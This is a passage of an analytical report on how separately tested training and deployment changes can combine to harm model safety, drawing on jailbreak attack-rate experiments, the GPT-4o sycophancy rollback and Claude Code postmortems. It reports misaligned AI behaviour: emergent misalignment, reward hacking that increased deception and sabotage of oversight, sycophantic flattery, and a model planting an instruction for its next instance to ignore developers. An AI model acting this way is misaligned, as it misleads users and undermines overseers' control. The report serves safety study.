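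Scores on the fine-tuning tasks would not have revealed these changes. Mistral's average code-completion score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 across the four combinations. Researchers have linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, but a developer can't use the stability of this direction as a substitute for testing behavior either. Distillation preserved the direction in Mistral much better than exposure did, yet exposure produced far fewer harmful answers.

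### Ordinary tasks in sequence

The same study contains a more direct test of harmless-looking changes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also fine-tuned models on the three tasks (completing Python code, summarizing German text and answering science questions) without either safety method, in all six orders, and measured attack success after each task. They don't report interactions between the tasks, but the published rates are enough to calculate them for every pair.

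| Tasks, in order | Llama: sum of separate effects | Llama: measured | Mistral: sum of separate effects | Mistral: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code, summaries** | 53.3% | 30.4% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| **Summaries, code** | 53.3% | 30.4% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| **Science, summaries** | 33.3% | 22.1% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| **Summaries, science** | 33.3% | 38.8% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| **Code, science** | 35.0% | 34.6% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
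| **Science, code** | 35.0% | 22.1% | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The predicted rates include the original model's rate, which is 5.8% for Llama and 52.1% for Mistral. The measured rate is below the prediction in ten of the twelve cases and above it by 5.5 and 2.5 points in the other two. With 240 requests per model, an interaction of this size could easily be due to chance.

Each of these tasks alone raised the attack success rate, and so did every sequence of all three, but the combined increase was smaller than the sum of the separate increases. Adding the three separate effects predicts a final rate of 57.9% for Llama and 88.7% for Mistral. The actual final rate was between 19.6% and 52.1% for Llama and between 57.9% and 76.2% for Mistral. A third model, Gemma-2 9B, started at 2.1% and ended between 5.8% and 15.4%.

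The effect of a task could change sign depending on the tasks before it. Training on code raised the original Llama model's attack success rate by 24.6 points, but lowered it by 14.2 points when the model had already been trained on summaries and science. After training on code, the rate was always between 19.6% and 30.4%, regardless of where it started. It seems that each task moves the model toward a certain level of safety instead of adding a fixed amount of harm. If so, adding up the tasks' separate effects is the wrong way to predict the result of a sequence. The final task matters most, and sequences that ended with science had the highest rates in both models.

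### Emergent misalignment and the starting model

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked the fine-tuned model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

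Fine-tuning a model on incorrect answers can make it misaligned. This is a side effect of one change, but testing whether it depends on other parts of the training pipeline can reveal an interaction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary version of GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version, which had no safety training, on incorrect answers. Safety training made no meaningful difference to the resulting misalignment.

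Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team trained two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with a reward signal that favored incorrect answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the other. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own outputs. A model without safety training may produce more harmful answers for the reward to reinforce.

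If so, removing safety training and introducing a faulty reward signal together could be worse than their separate effects would predict. But this comparison doesn't establish an interaction. The helpful-only model may have had a higher misalignment score to begin with, as did the helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which started at 7%. The team also chose each model's latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent, so the amount of training could differ between models. And the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-4o while the reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini, so the difference in results between the two methods might be partly due to the models.

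In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored models on hundreds of questions before and after fine-tuning them on bad data. For most of the fine-tuned models, the scores correlated with those of the pre-trained model they descended from, but only at about 0.3. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterward. But the same starting model misbehaved on different questions when fine-tuned on different data, so the outcome depends on both the starting model and the data.

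In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training settings affected misalignment mainly through how well the model learned the data. In most of the experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tried several learning rate schedules on a dataset of risky financial advice and found none that gave a meaningfully safer model at the same or lower loss. This suggests that a setting that helps the model learn faster, which is an improvement when the data are good, could increase misalignment when some of the data are bad. Zhang and colleagues did not test this interaction by training with and without such a setting on both good and partly bad data.

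The effect of extra training on safety can depend on the language used for testing. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages, found that extra passes through the data usually made little difference to safety on English tests. On tests in the language of the fine-tuning data, extra passes sometimes reduced harmful answers, possibly because the model had become less capable.

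### Mixing in safe data

Evidence is mixed on whether adding safety examples to a fine-tuning dataset offsets harm from the rest of the data, though developers often add them and assume that it does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

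*Conditional misalignment* also tests different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Misalignment averaged over all questions rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it was highest at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared abruptly above a threshold. A developer who tested only the lowest and highest shares could miss the worst mixture for a particular question.

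Safety examples may also fail because they cover the wrong situation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate for research but led to misaligned behavior in privacy-sensitive settings. The misalignment rate didn't fall steadily as the number of added general safety examples rose from 500 to 4,000, and it stayed high even when there were four times as many safety examples as task examples.

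These results show the effect of safety data only when the problematic data are already present. Calculating an interaction would also require the effect of the same safety data without the problematic data. But a decision to approve a particular mixture depends more on the result for that mixture than on this missing result.

### Reward hacking and later safety training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. So a model could look safe on general questions even though it had become more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

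Reward hacking may also interact with safety training. At least three parts of the training pipeline could matter: whether the model has learned about possible hacks, whether its training tasks can be hacked, and whether it later receives safety training on ordinary conversations. Knowing about hacks might have no effect unless a task rewards using them, and a hackable task might be harmless if the model never finds the hack.

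Testing all combinations of the three changes would take eight models, and each would need to be tested in both conversations and coding tasks. If the later safety training improved behavior only in conversations, an evaluation that used only conversations would suggest the training had worked and miss the harmful behavior that remained in coding tasks.

### Random variation in safety scores

Safety scores can vary a lot between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each pairing. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled from 73% to 82%.

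A range of nine points across five runs implies a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, an interaction calculated from four single runs, one per combination, would have a standard error of about eight points, so a real interaction of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise. The 21-point interaction between safety prompts is much larger and comes from repeated runs.

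Fraser and colleagues also found that the comparison can change with temperature, a setting used after training. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, and it increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

### Which combinations the studies tested

The table groups the main comparisons by whether they include all four combinations. Interactions are in percentage points, and a positive value means the combined result is less safe than expected from the separate effects.

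| Study | Two factors | Combinations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lyu and colleagues** | Safety prompt in training; safety prompt in use | All four | +21.2; each helps alone, but together they harm |
| **Kolbeinsson and colleagues** | GD unlearning; LoRA edits | All four, in both orders | +30 or +6, depending on the order |
| **Kolbeinsson and colleagues** | RMU unlearning; GPTQ compression | All four, in both orders | 0 or +18, depending on the order |
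| **Ruellan and Benavides-Prado** | Exposure; distillation | All four | +29.0 and +33.6, largely a floor effect |
| **Ruellan and Benavides-Prado** | Pairs of ordinary tasks | All four, in both orders | Between −22.9 and +5.5; mostly negative |
| **Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues** | Safety training; reward for incorrect answers | Both starting models with the faulty reward; no interaction calculated | More misalignment without safety training |
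| **Zhang and colleagues** | Fine-tuning data; learning rate schedule | Several schedules on one dataset | No schedule clearly safer at equal loss |
| ***Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*** | Task data; safety data | Several amounts of safety data added to the task data | No reliable reduction in misalignment |

The complete experiments show that large interactions in safety outcomes exist, and that a change can help in one pipeline and harm in another. They don't show how common such interactions are. The 30-point result is one of the largest among hundreds of combinations, and many others in the same study were almost additive. Researchers are also more likely to study pairs of changes they expect to conflict.

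These experiments also don't closely resemble a typical model update. They mostly test two substantial changes to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sengupta measured interactions among five changes, but only in their effect on loss. None of the safety experiments here measures interactions among several modest changes to data and reward signals, like those OpenAI combined in its GPT-4o update.

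Factorial experiments that measure safety outcomes appear to be rare, although Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reported one in 2026. The main gap between the evidence on loss and the claim about safety is that there is little direct evidence on whether changes that each pass a safety test can together produce a model that fails it.

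## Reports from deployed systems

Incidents in deployed systems offer some evidence on the question the safety experiments left open. OpenAI suspects that the training changes in an April 2025 ChatGPT update worked badly together, although each had looked good alone. It has explained how it assembled and reviewed the update, but not how much each change contributed to the problem.

### The GPT-4o update

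In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, often with many minor adjustments that the company had tested separately.

The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined.

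OpenAI suspects that the changes weakened the primary reward signal. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The invented example of three reward signals fits this explanation, but fresher data and memory aren't reward signals, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they would weaken one.

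OpenAI reports no ablation that separates the changes, such as a sycophancy score for the model with only the feedback signal or with everything except that signal. At least three explanations therefore remain possible. The feedback signal could have caused nearly all the sycophancy, several changes could each have added a little, or some changes could have worsened the effects of others.

The changes may not even have been harmless individually. They looked beneficial on the measures OpenAI used, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A single change could have made the model much more flattering and still passed.

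### How the update passed review

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to different versions of a product, and the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it.

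Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers. It launched the model and later called that decision wrong.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more detailed account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate models with slightly different recipes, chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. A candidate known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

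This suggests that sycophancy could also arise without any interaction between training changes. If users like flattery, choosing the candidate they like best tends to select a flattering model. The A/B test would then have helped cause the problem as well as failing to detect it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy.

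OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) late that night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. So the changes described in OpenAI's account can't explain all of the sycophancy, because some of it was already in the baseline.

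OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and check models more thoroughly against its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These reforms could catch a bad model whether or not its training changes interact, but OpenAI didn't promise to measure how those changes combine.

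### One cause or several

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Three days later, the company described several changes that may have contributed together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining the update, called HH, traced the problem to one cause, which was that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. They don't say whether anyone retrained the model without that weighting.

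These explanations are compatible if the feedback signal was the largest cause and other changes made its effect worse. The difference could also reflect a change of mind or a simplified account given to reporters. Later summaries can make the evidence look clearer than it is. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models affect novices, attributes the weakened primary signal to the new feedback signal alone, whereas OpenAI attributed it to the changes combined.

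In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimization, in which training raises a score so far that it no longer reflects what the developer wants. He infers that OpenAI trained a model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its predictions were too easy to exploit. He also argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations. His claim that reinforcement learning will always optimize the simplest of several rewards is too strong, since the weights given to the rewards also matter. Lambert notes another possible cause, which is that OpenAI changed the system prompt along with the model.

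More recent experiments show that some of the suspected causes can increase sycophancy in other models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first scored how strongly each of two answers validated the user, then checked which answer people preferred. People preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

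The averages are small, but when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Feedback from one group of users can therefore reward agreement with invalid claims, while feedback from another slightly discourages it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to provoke sycophantic agreement and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This is stronger evidence that memory increases sycophancy than OpenAI had in 2025, although putting a profile before every message isn't the same as ChatGPT's memory feature.

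They studied preference data and personalization separately and did not test the GPT-4o update. If user profiles increased sycophancy more in a model trained with the feedback signal than in one trained without it, that would support part of OpenAI's explanation.

### A reward that spread through later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the closest 2026 report of a behavior arising from several parts of training, though the problem it describes is much less serious. It explains why OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

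After GPT-5.4 made the habit of mentioning goblins more obvious, OpenAI found that it was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI also compared pairs of training outputs on the same task, one with creature words and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the output with creature words.

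OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as goblin and gremlin mentions rose with the prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it, as a side effect of that one reward signal. Training and the prompt therefore barely interact when measured as ratios, although the number of goblin mentions increased much more with the prompt.

The reward may have interacted with a later stage of training. OpenAI reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This reuse would not spread mentions of goblins if the outputs contained none, but once the reward had made them common, fine-tuning could teach the model to mention goblins even more. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many creature words in its fine-tuning data.

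OpenAI reports no test of this interaction. Its fix doesn't separate the causes either, because OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI told it in a prompt to avoid the creatures when writing code. A faulty reward can therefore keep affecting later models through the data it helped create.

### A prompt instruction that passed its tests

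Faults in the software around a model should be easier to isolate, because engineers can switch a component on and off without training a new model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 23, 2026, covers three such faults that affected Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude models.

One fault came from an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no regressions, and released it with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16.

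While investigating user complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 and concluded that it had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

The published results don't show that the combination was necessary for the drop, because Anthropic gives no result on the same evaluation for the instruction without the other prompt changes. The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they covered less. If so, the instruction alone could have caused it.

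The similar drop in both models makes it less likely that the problem depended on something specific to Opus 4.7. But Anthropic doesn't report how much the score normally varies, and a 3% drop on one of many evaluations could partly be chance. Withdrawing the instruction is easier to justify than the claim about what caused the drop, since reverting a prompt is easy.

Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure their effects. It will also release risky changes gradually. If two instructions each cause the same harm, removing one line at a time could still miss it, because the other instruction would remain.

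### Changes that hide faults

An unrelated change helped hide another fault in Claude Code. On March 26, Anthropic released an update to save computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

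Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the versions that customers used. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

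Here one change reduces the harm caused by another, but the fault remains. Someone who later removes the protective change will appear to have caused the fault.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in how Claude chose its next token on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation, and in August 2025 they released what they believed was a proper fix.

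The fix made the workaround look unnecessary, so they removed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on.

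Anthropic confirmed the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected the bug also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The diagnosis is still better supported than OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o, because engineers built a small example that gave the wrong result on TPUs and the correct one on ordinary processors.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o has the same structure. If the primary reward signal was holding back a tendency toward sycophancy, the model could look safe while the tendency remained. A change that weakened the signal would reveal an existing problem. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not published a test that isolates this mechanism.

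### A small fault made larger

The September 2025 postmortem also contains the clearest numerical example of one deployed change making another worse. On August 5, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

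The table shows the share of misrouted requests, with zeros where routing works correctly by definition.

| | Before the load-balancing change | After the change, at the worst hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct routing** | 0% | 0% |
| **Faulty routing** | 0.8% | 16% |

The interaction is 16 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 15.2 points. This is a peak, so the average was presumably lower, and ordinary changes in traffic could have contributed. But it is clear that the routing fault had a small effect until the load-balancing change exposed many more requests to it.

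About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation often went to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others. When complaints rose on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to what looked like a standard load-balancing change. Its evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

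### Faults that merely overlap

Several faults at once can look like an interaction to users, even if none changes the effect of another. The dates of the 2026 faults in Claude Code help to distinguish simultaneous faults from an interaction.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower default reasoning effort** | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| **Repeated deletion of reasoning** | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
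| **Limits on response length** | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic introduced the length limits six days after fixing the bug that deleted reasoning, so these two faults could have overlapped only on installations that people hadn't updated. The lower reasoning effort and the deletion bug overlapped from March 26 to April 7. They might have made each other worse, but Anthropic reports no test of this. It attributes the confusing pattern of complaints to each change affecting different traffic on a different schedule.

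Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had a less clear decline in late 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that his team found no single large fault and attributed the complaints to "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarizing a long conversation to make room for more text also reduced performance. A bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions.

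The team evaluated two months of prompt changes and concluded that the changes had not contributed to the complaints. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and began removing another 80. Removing flags reduces the number of possible combinations, so it can help even if nobody knows which combinations cause trouble. But the report does not show that the faults changed one another's effects. Several small faults affecting different users would be enough to explain the complaints.

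### Missing causes and missing successes

Finding what caused a behavior after training is difficult even when the developer has all the records. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes one case in which an unreleased model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its own working summaries. One instruction told the next instance of the model to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain this. As Mediafax describes them, OpenAI traced none of the six cases to a combination of training changes.

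Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Taking such measurements while training an update like GPT-4o's could give a developer more evidence than a list of possible causes compiled after the launch.

Incident reports also can't show how often training changes combine badly. OpenAI cautions that its six reports are individual cases and don't measure how often its models behave this way. Developers tend to investigate when users complain, so interactions that improve a model, or damage it in ways few people notice, are less likely to be reported. OpenAI withdrew one of its GPT-4o updates but hasn't published how the changes in the others combined, so those updates don't provide a rate either.

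## What it costs to test for interactions

A developer has to train extra models to measure how changes combine, and the number of possible models grows much faster than the number of changes. Twenty changes that can each be on or off give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete pipelines.

Measuring every pair takes far fewer models than that, because the pairs can share a baseline and the single-change models. Applying the four-model formula to every pair then takes one baseline, 20 single-change models and 190 two-change models, or 211 in total. Extending it to triples raises the total to 1,351. But even 211 full-size runs would be far too expensive for a large model, and the noise can't be estimated from one run of each pipeline.

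### Learning from fewer runs

Cheaper designs work only if the interactions have a convenient form. The table compares four of them for 20 changes.

| Design | Models to train | What it can find | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening design** | 24 | Changes with large average effects | Interactions distort the averages |
| **Leave-one-out** | 21 | Changes that a failure depends on | Two changes each cause the failure |
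| **Two groups of ten** | 4 | The total interaction between the groups | Positive and negative interactions cancel |
| **Bisection after a failure** | About 5 to 10 | The change or pair responsible | Some changes hide the failure, or the test is noisy |

A screening design varies all the changes at once and estimates their main effects. One common kind, the Plackett–Burman design, can handle 20 changes in 24 runs. Meyer and Box (1992), in *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, show that the usual analysis of such small designs can miss interactions and important factors involved in them, especially in Plackett–Burman designs whose number of runs isn't a power of two, such as the 24-run design above. Their alternative calculates the probability that each factor matters while allowing for interactions.

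Main effects still give some warning of a harmful combination. Suppose a harmful behavior becomes 10 percentage points more common only when *k* particular changes are all present. Each of those changes has a main effect of 10 ÷ 2^(k−1) points, averaged over every combination of the other changes. That is 5 points when *k* is 2, but only about 0.6 points when *k* is 5. A screening design could therefore flag both changes in a harmful pair but miss a harmful group of five. Because of aliasing, it could also flag changes that had nothing to do with the harm.

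Leave-one-out runs, which each remove one change from the full recipe, can detect failures that need several changes together. If a failure needs five of 20 changes, removing any one of those five prevents it, so 20 runs identify all five. But if two changes each cause the failure on their own, no single removal prevents it.

Testing whole groups saves more runs. A developer can split 20 changes into two groups of ten, treat each group as one change, and apply the four-model formula. The result is the sum of all interactions that involve changes from both groups, including those of the 100 pairs with one change in each group. The other 90 pairs are inside the groups, so finding their interactions takes further splits.

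Software testers use another shortcut, the covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every small group of parameters. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an example with ten on-off parameters. Thirteen tests include all eight combinations for every group of three, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests. Thirteen are enough because each test covers one combination for each of the 120 groups of three.

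A single model with all the changes contains every pair and triple, so testing it would reveal any harmful combination that no other change masks. The covering array also tests each triple with some of the other changes absent, which helps when one change masks another, as happened in Claude Code. However, this method relies on the failure being obvious whenever its cause is present, which is reasonable to expect of a crash but not of a behavior whose rate rises from 3% to 4%.

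### Tracing a failure to its causes

If the combined model fails, the developer can search for the cause by repeatedly halving the set of changes. If just one of 20 changes is responsible, the developer trains a model with ten of them, keeps whichever half must contain the faulty change, and repeats. This takes at most five training runs.

Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, extends the idea to failures with several causes. His method, delta debugging, searches for a minimal set of changes that makes a program fail. When an upgrade to the debugger GDB changed 178,000 lines and caused a failure, the method isolated the one change responsible within a few hours. Halving would have needed about 18 tests if every selection of the changed lines had produced a program that ran.

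Suppose that a model fails only when changes 3 and 14 are both present. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Train one model with changes 1–10 and another with changes 11–20. Both pass, so the failure needs changes from both halves.
2. Keep all of changes 11–20 and search changes 1–10 by halving. This takes up to four runs and finds change 3.
3. Keep all of changes 1–10 and search changes 11–20 in the same way to find change 14.

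The search takes at most ten runs, while testing pairs one by one could take 190. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applies the same algorithm to program inputs and executed statements. A developer could also use it on blocks of training data, but would have to retrain the model for every test.

Noise makes the search less reliable for trained models. If each test is correct 95% of the time, ten tests are all correct only about 60% of the time, and one early mistake can send the search into the wrong half. The search also can't begin until an evaluation detects the failure. Delta debugging might have identified which changes made GPT-4o sycophantic, but only after OpenAI had a way to measure sycophancy.

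### Why interactions are harder to measure

Measuring an interaction also takes more repeated runs than measuring a main effect. Suppose that a developer trains *N* models, divided equally among the four combinations of changes A and B. Models trained with the same pipeline but different seeds have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of A is the difference between two averages over *N*/2 models each, while the interaction combines four averages over *N*/4 models each:

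**standard error of main effect = √[σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)] = 2σ ÷ √N**

**standard error of interaction = √[4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)] = 4σ ÷ √N**

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its standard error is four times as large relative to its size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many models.

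This is the reasoning in Gelman (2023), *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, which also explains when the figure is lower. An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many runs, and one twice as large needs no more runs than the main effect. In the earlier example, where the main effect was 5 points and the interaction was 8, the interaction would need only about 1.6 times as many runs. Once a developer has chosen the right pair, confirming a large interaction therefore takes fairly few runs, while confirming a modest one takes many.

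Small experiments can also overestimate the size of an interaction. In an example from Gelman, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

Developers often measure a change only against the baseline, which compares two combinations. Estimating an interaction requires all four, and the estimate's standard error is √2 times that of the measured effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if a two-group experiment measures an effect with 100 people, a four-group experiment needs 800 to be as likely to detect that a second factor weakens the effect by 70%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer testing whether a new change weakens a safety measure.

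The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much the outcome varies between seeds. If it varies as much as in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, training one model for each combination gives the interaction a standard error of about eight points. Reducing this to two points takes 16 models for each combination, or 64 models to study a single pair of changes. Sampling more answers from each model wouldn't help, because the variation is between models.

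A balanced experiment uses each run to estimate many pairwise interactions. Sengupta used 32 main runs and about 9.6 billion training tokens, not counting preliminary tuning. Each of the ten pairwise interactions, as defined by the four-model formula, has a standard error of about 0.0025 nats. Testing the baseline, each single change and each pair of changes separately would take 128 runs to reach the same precision, eight for each of 16 pipelines. The drawback of the smaller experiment is aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from others.

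Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If none of the 190 pairs interacted and the developer tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about nine or ten would appear to interact by chance. A stricter threshold prevents most of these errors but requires more runs to detect real interactions.

### Rare behaviors

Some of the behaviors that matter most for safety are rare, and the developer has to sample many answers to see them at all. If a behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of independent answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the number of answers must be

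**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers, *n* is about 30,000. A service that gives a million answers a day would produce this behavior about 100 times a day, but a test of 1,000 answers would probably not show it. Sampling 30,000 answers from each of the 211 models in the pairwise plan would take about 6.3 million answers, and sampling that many from every possible pipeline would take about 31 billion.

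Seeing a behavior once is much easier than measuring a change in its rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of one in 10,000 answers from a rate of two in 10,000, a developer needs about 235,000 answers from each model. Detecting an interaction takes even more. Suppose the behavior occurs once in 10,000 answers at baseline, twice with either change alone and four times with both. If the two effects simply added, it would occur three times with both, so the interaction is one extra occurrence in 10,000. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 700,000 answers from each of the four models.

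These figures assume independent answers. If many of the answers come from similar prompts, they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The calculation also covers only the four models tested, so variation between seeds adds to the uncertainty. Generating answers usually costs far less than training a model, so a large sample from one combined model is more practical than moderate samples from hundreds of models.

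### Base rates from engineering and software

If interactions were known to be rare, a developer could justify skipping most of these tests. Other fields have tried to measure how common they are. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) analyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to quantify regularities in main effects and interactions.

Even if the rate of interaction were low, a developer with many changes should expect some pairs to interact. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, so if one pair in ten interacted, there would be 19 interacting pairs on average. At one pair in a hundred, there would still be about two.

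The rate also depends on what counts as an interaction. Six of Sengupta's ten pairwise contrasts exceeded the margin for noise, but none reached Sengupta's practical threshold of 0.02 nats. The interaction rate for this small set of changes is therefore 60% if the developer counts every interaction distinguishable from noise, or zero if the developer counts only those large enough to matter. The published experiments that Li analyzed are also an imperfect guide to ordinary pipeline changes, because researchers tend to include factors they expect to be important.

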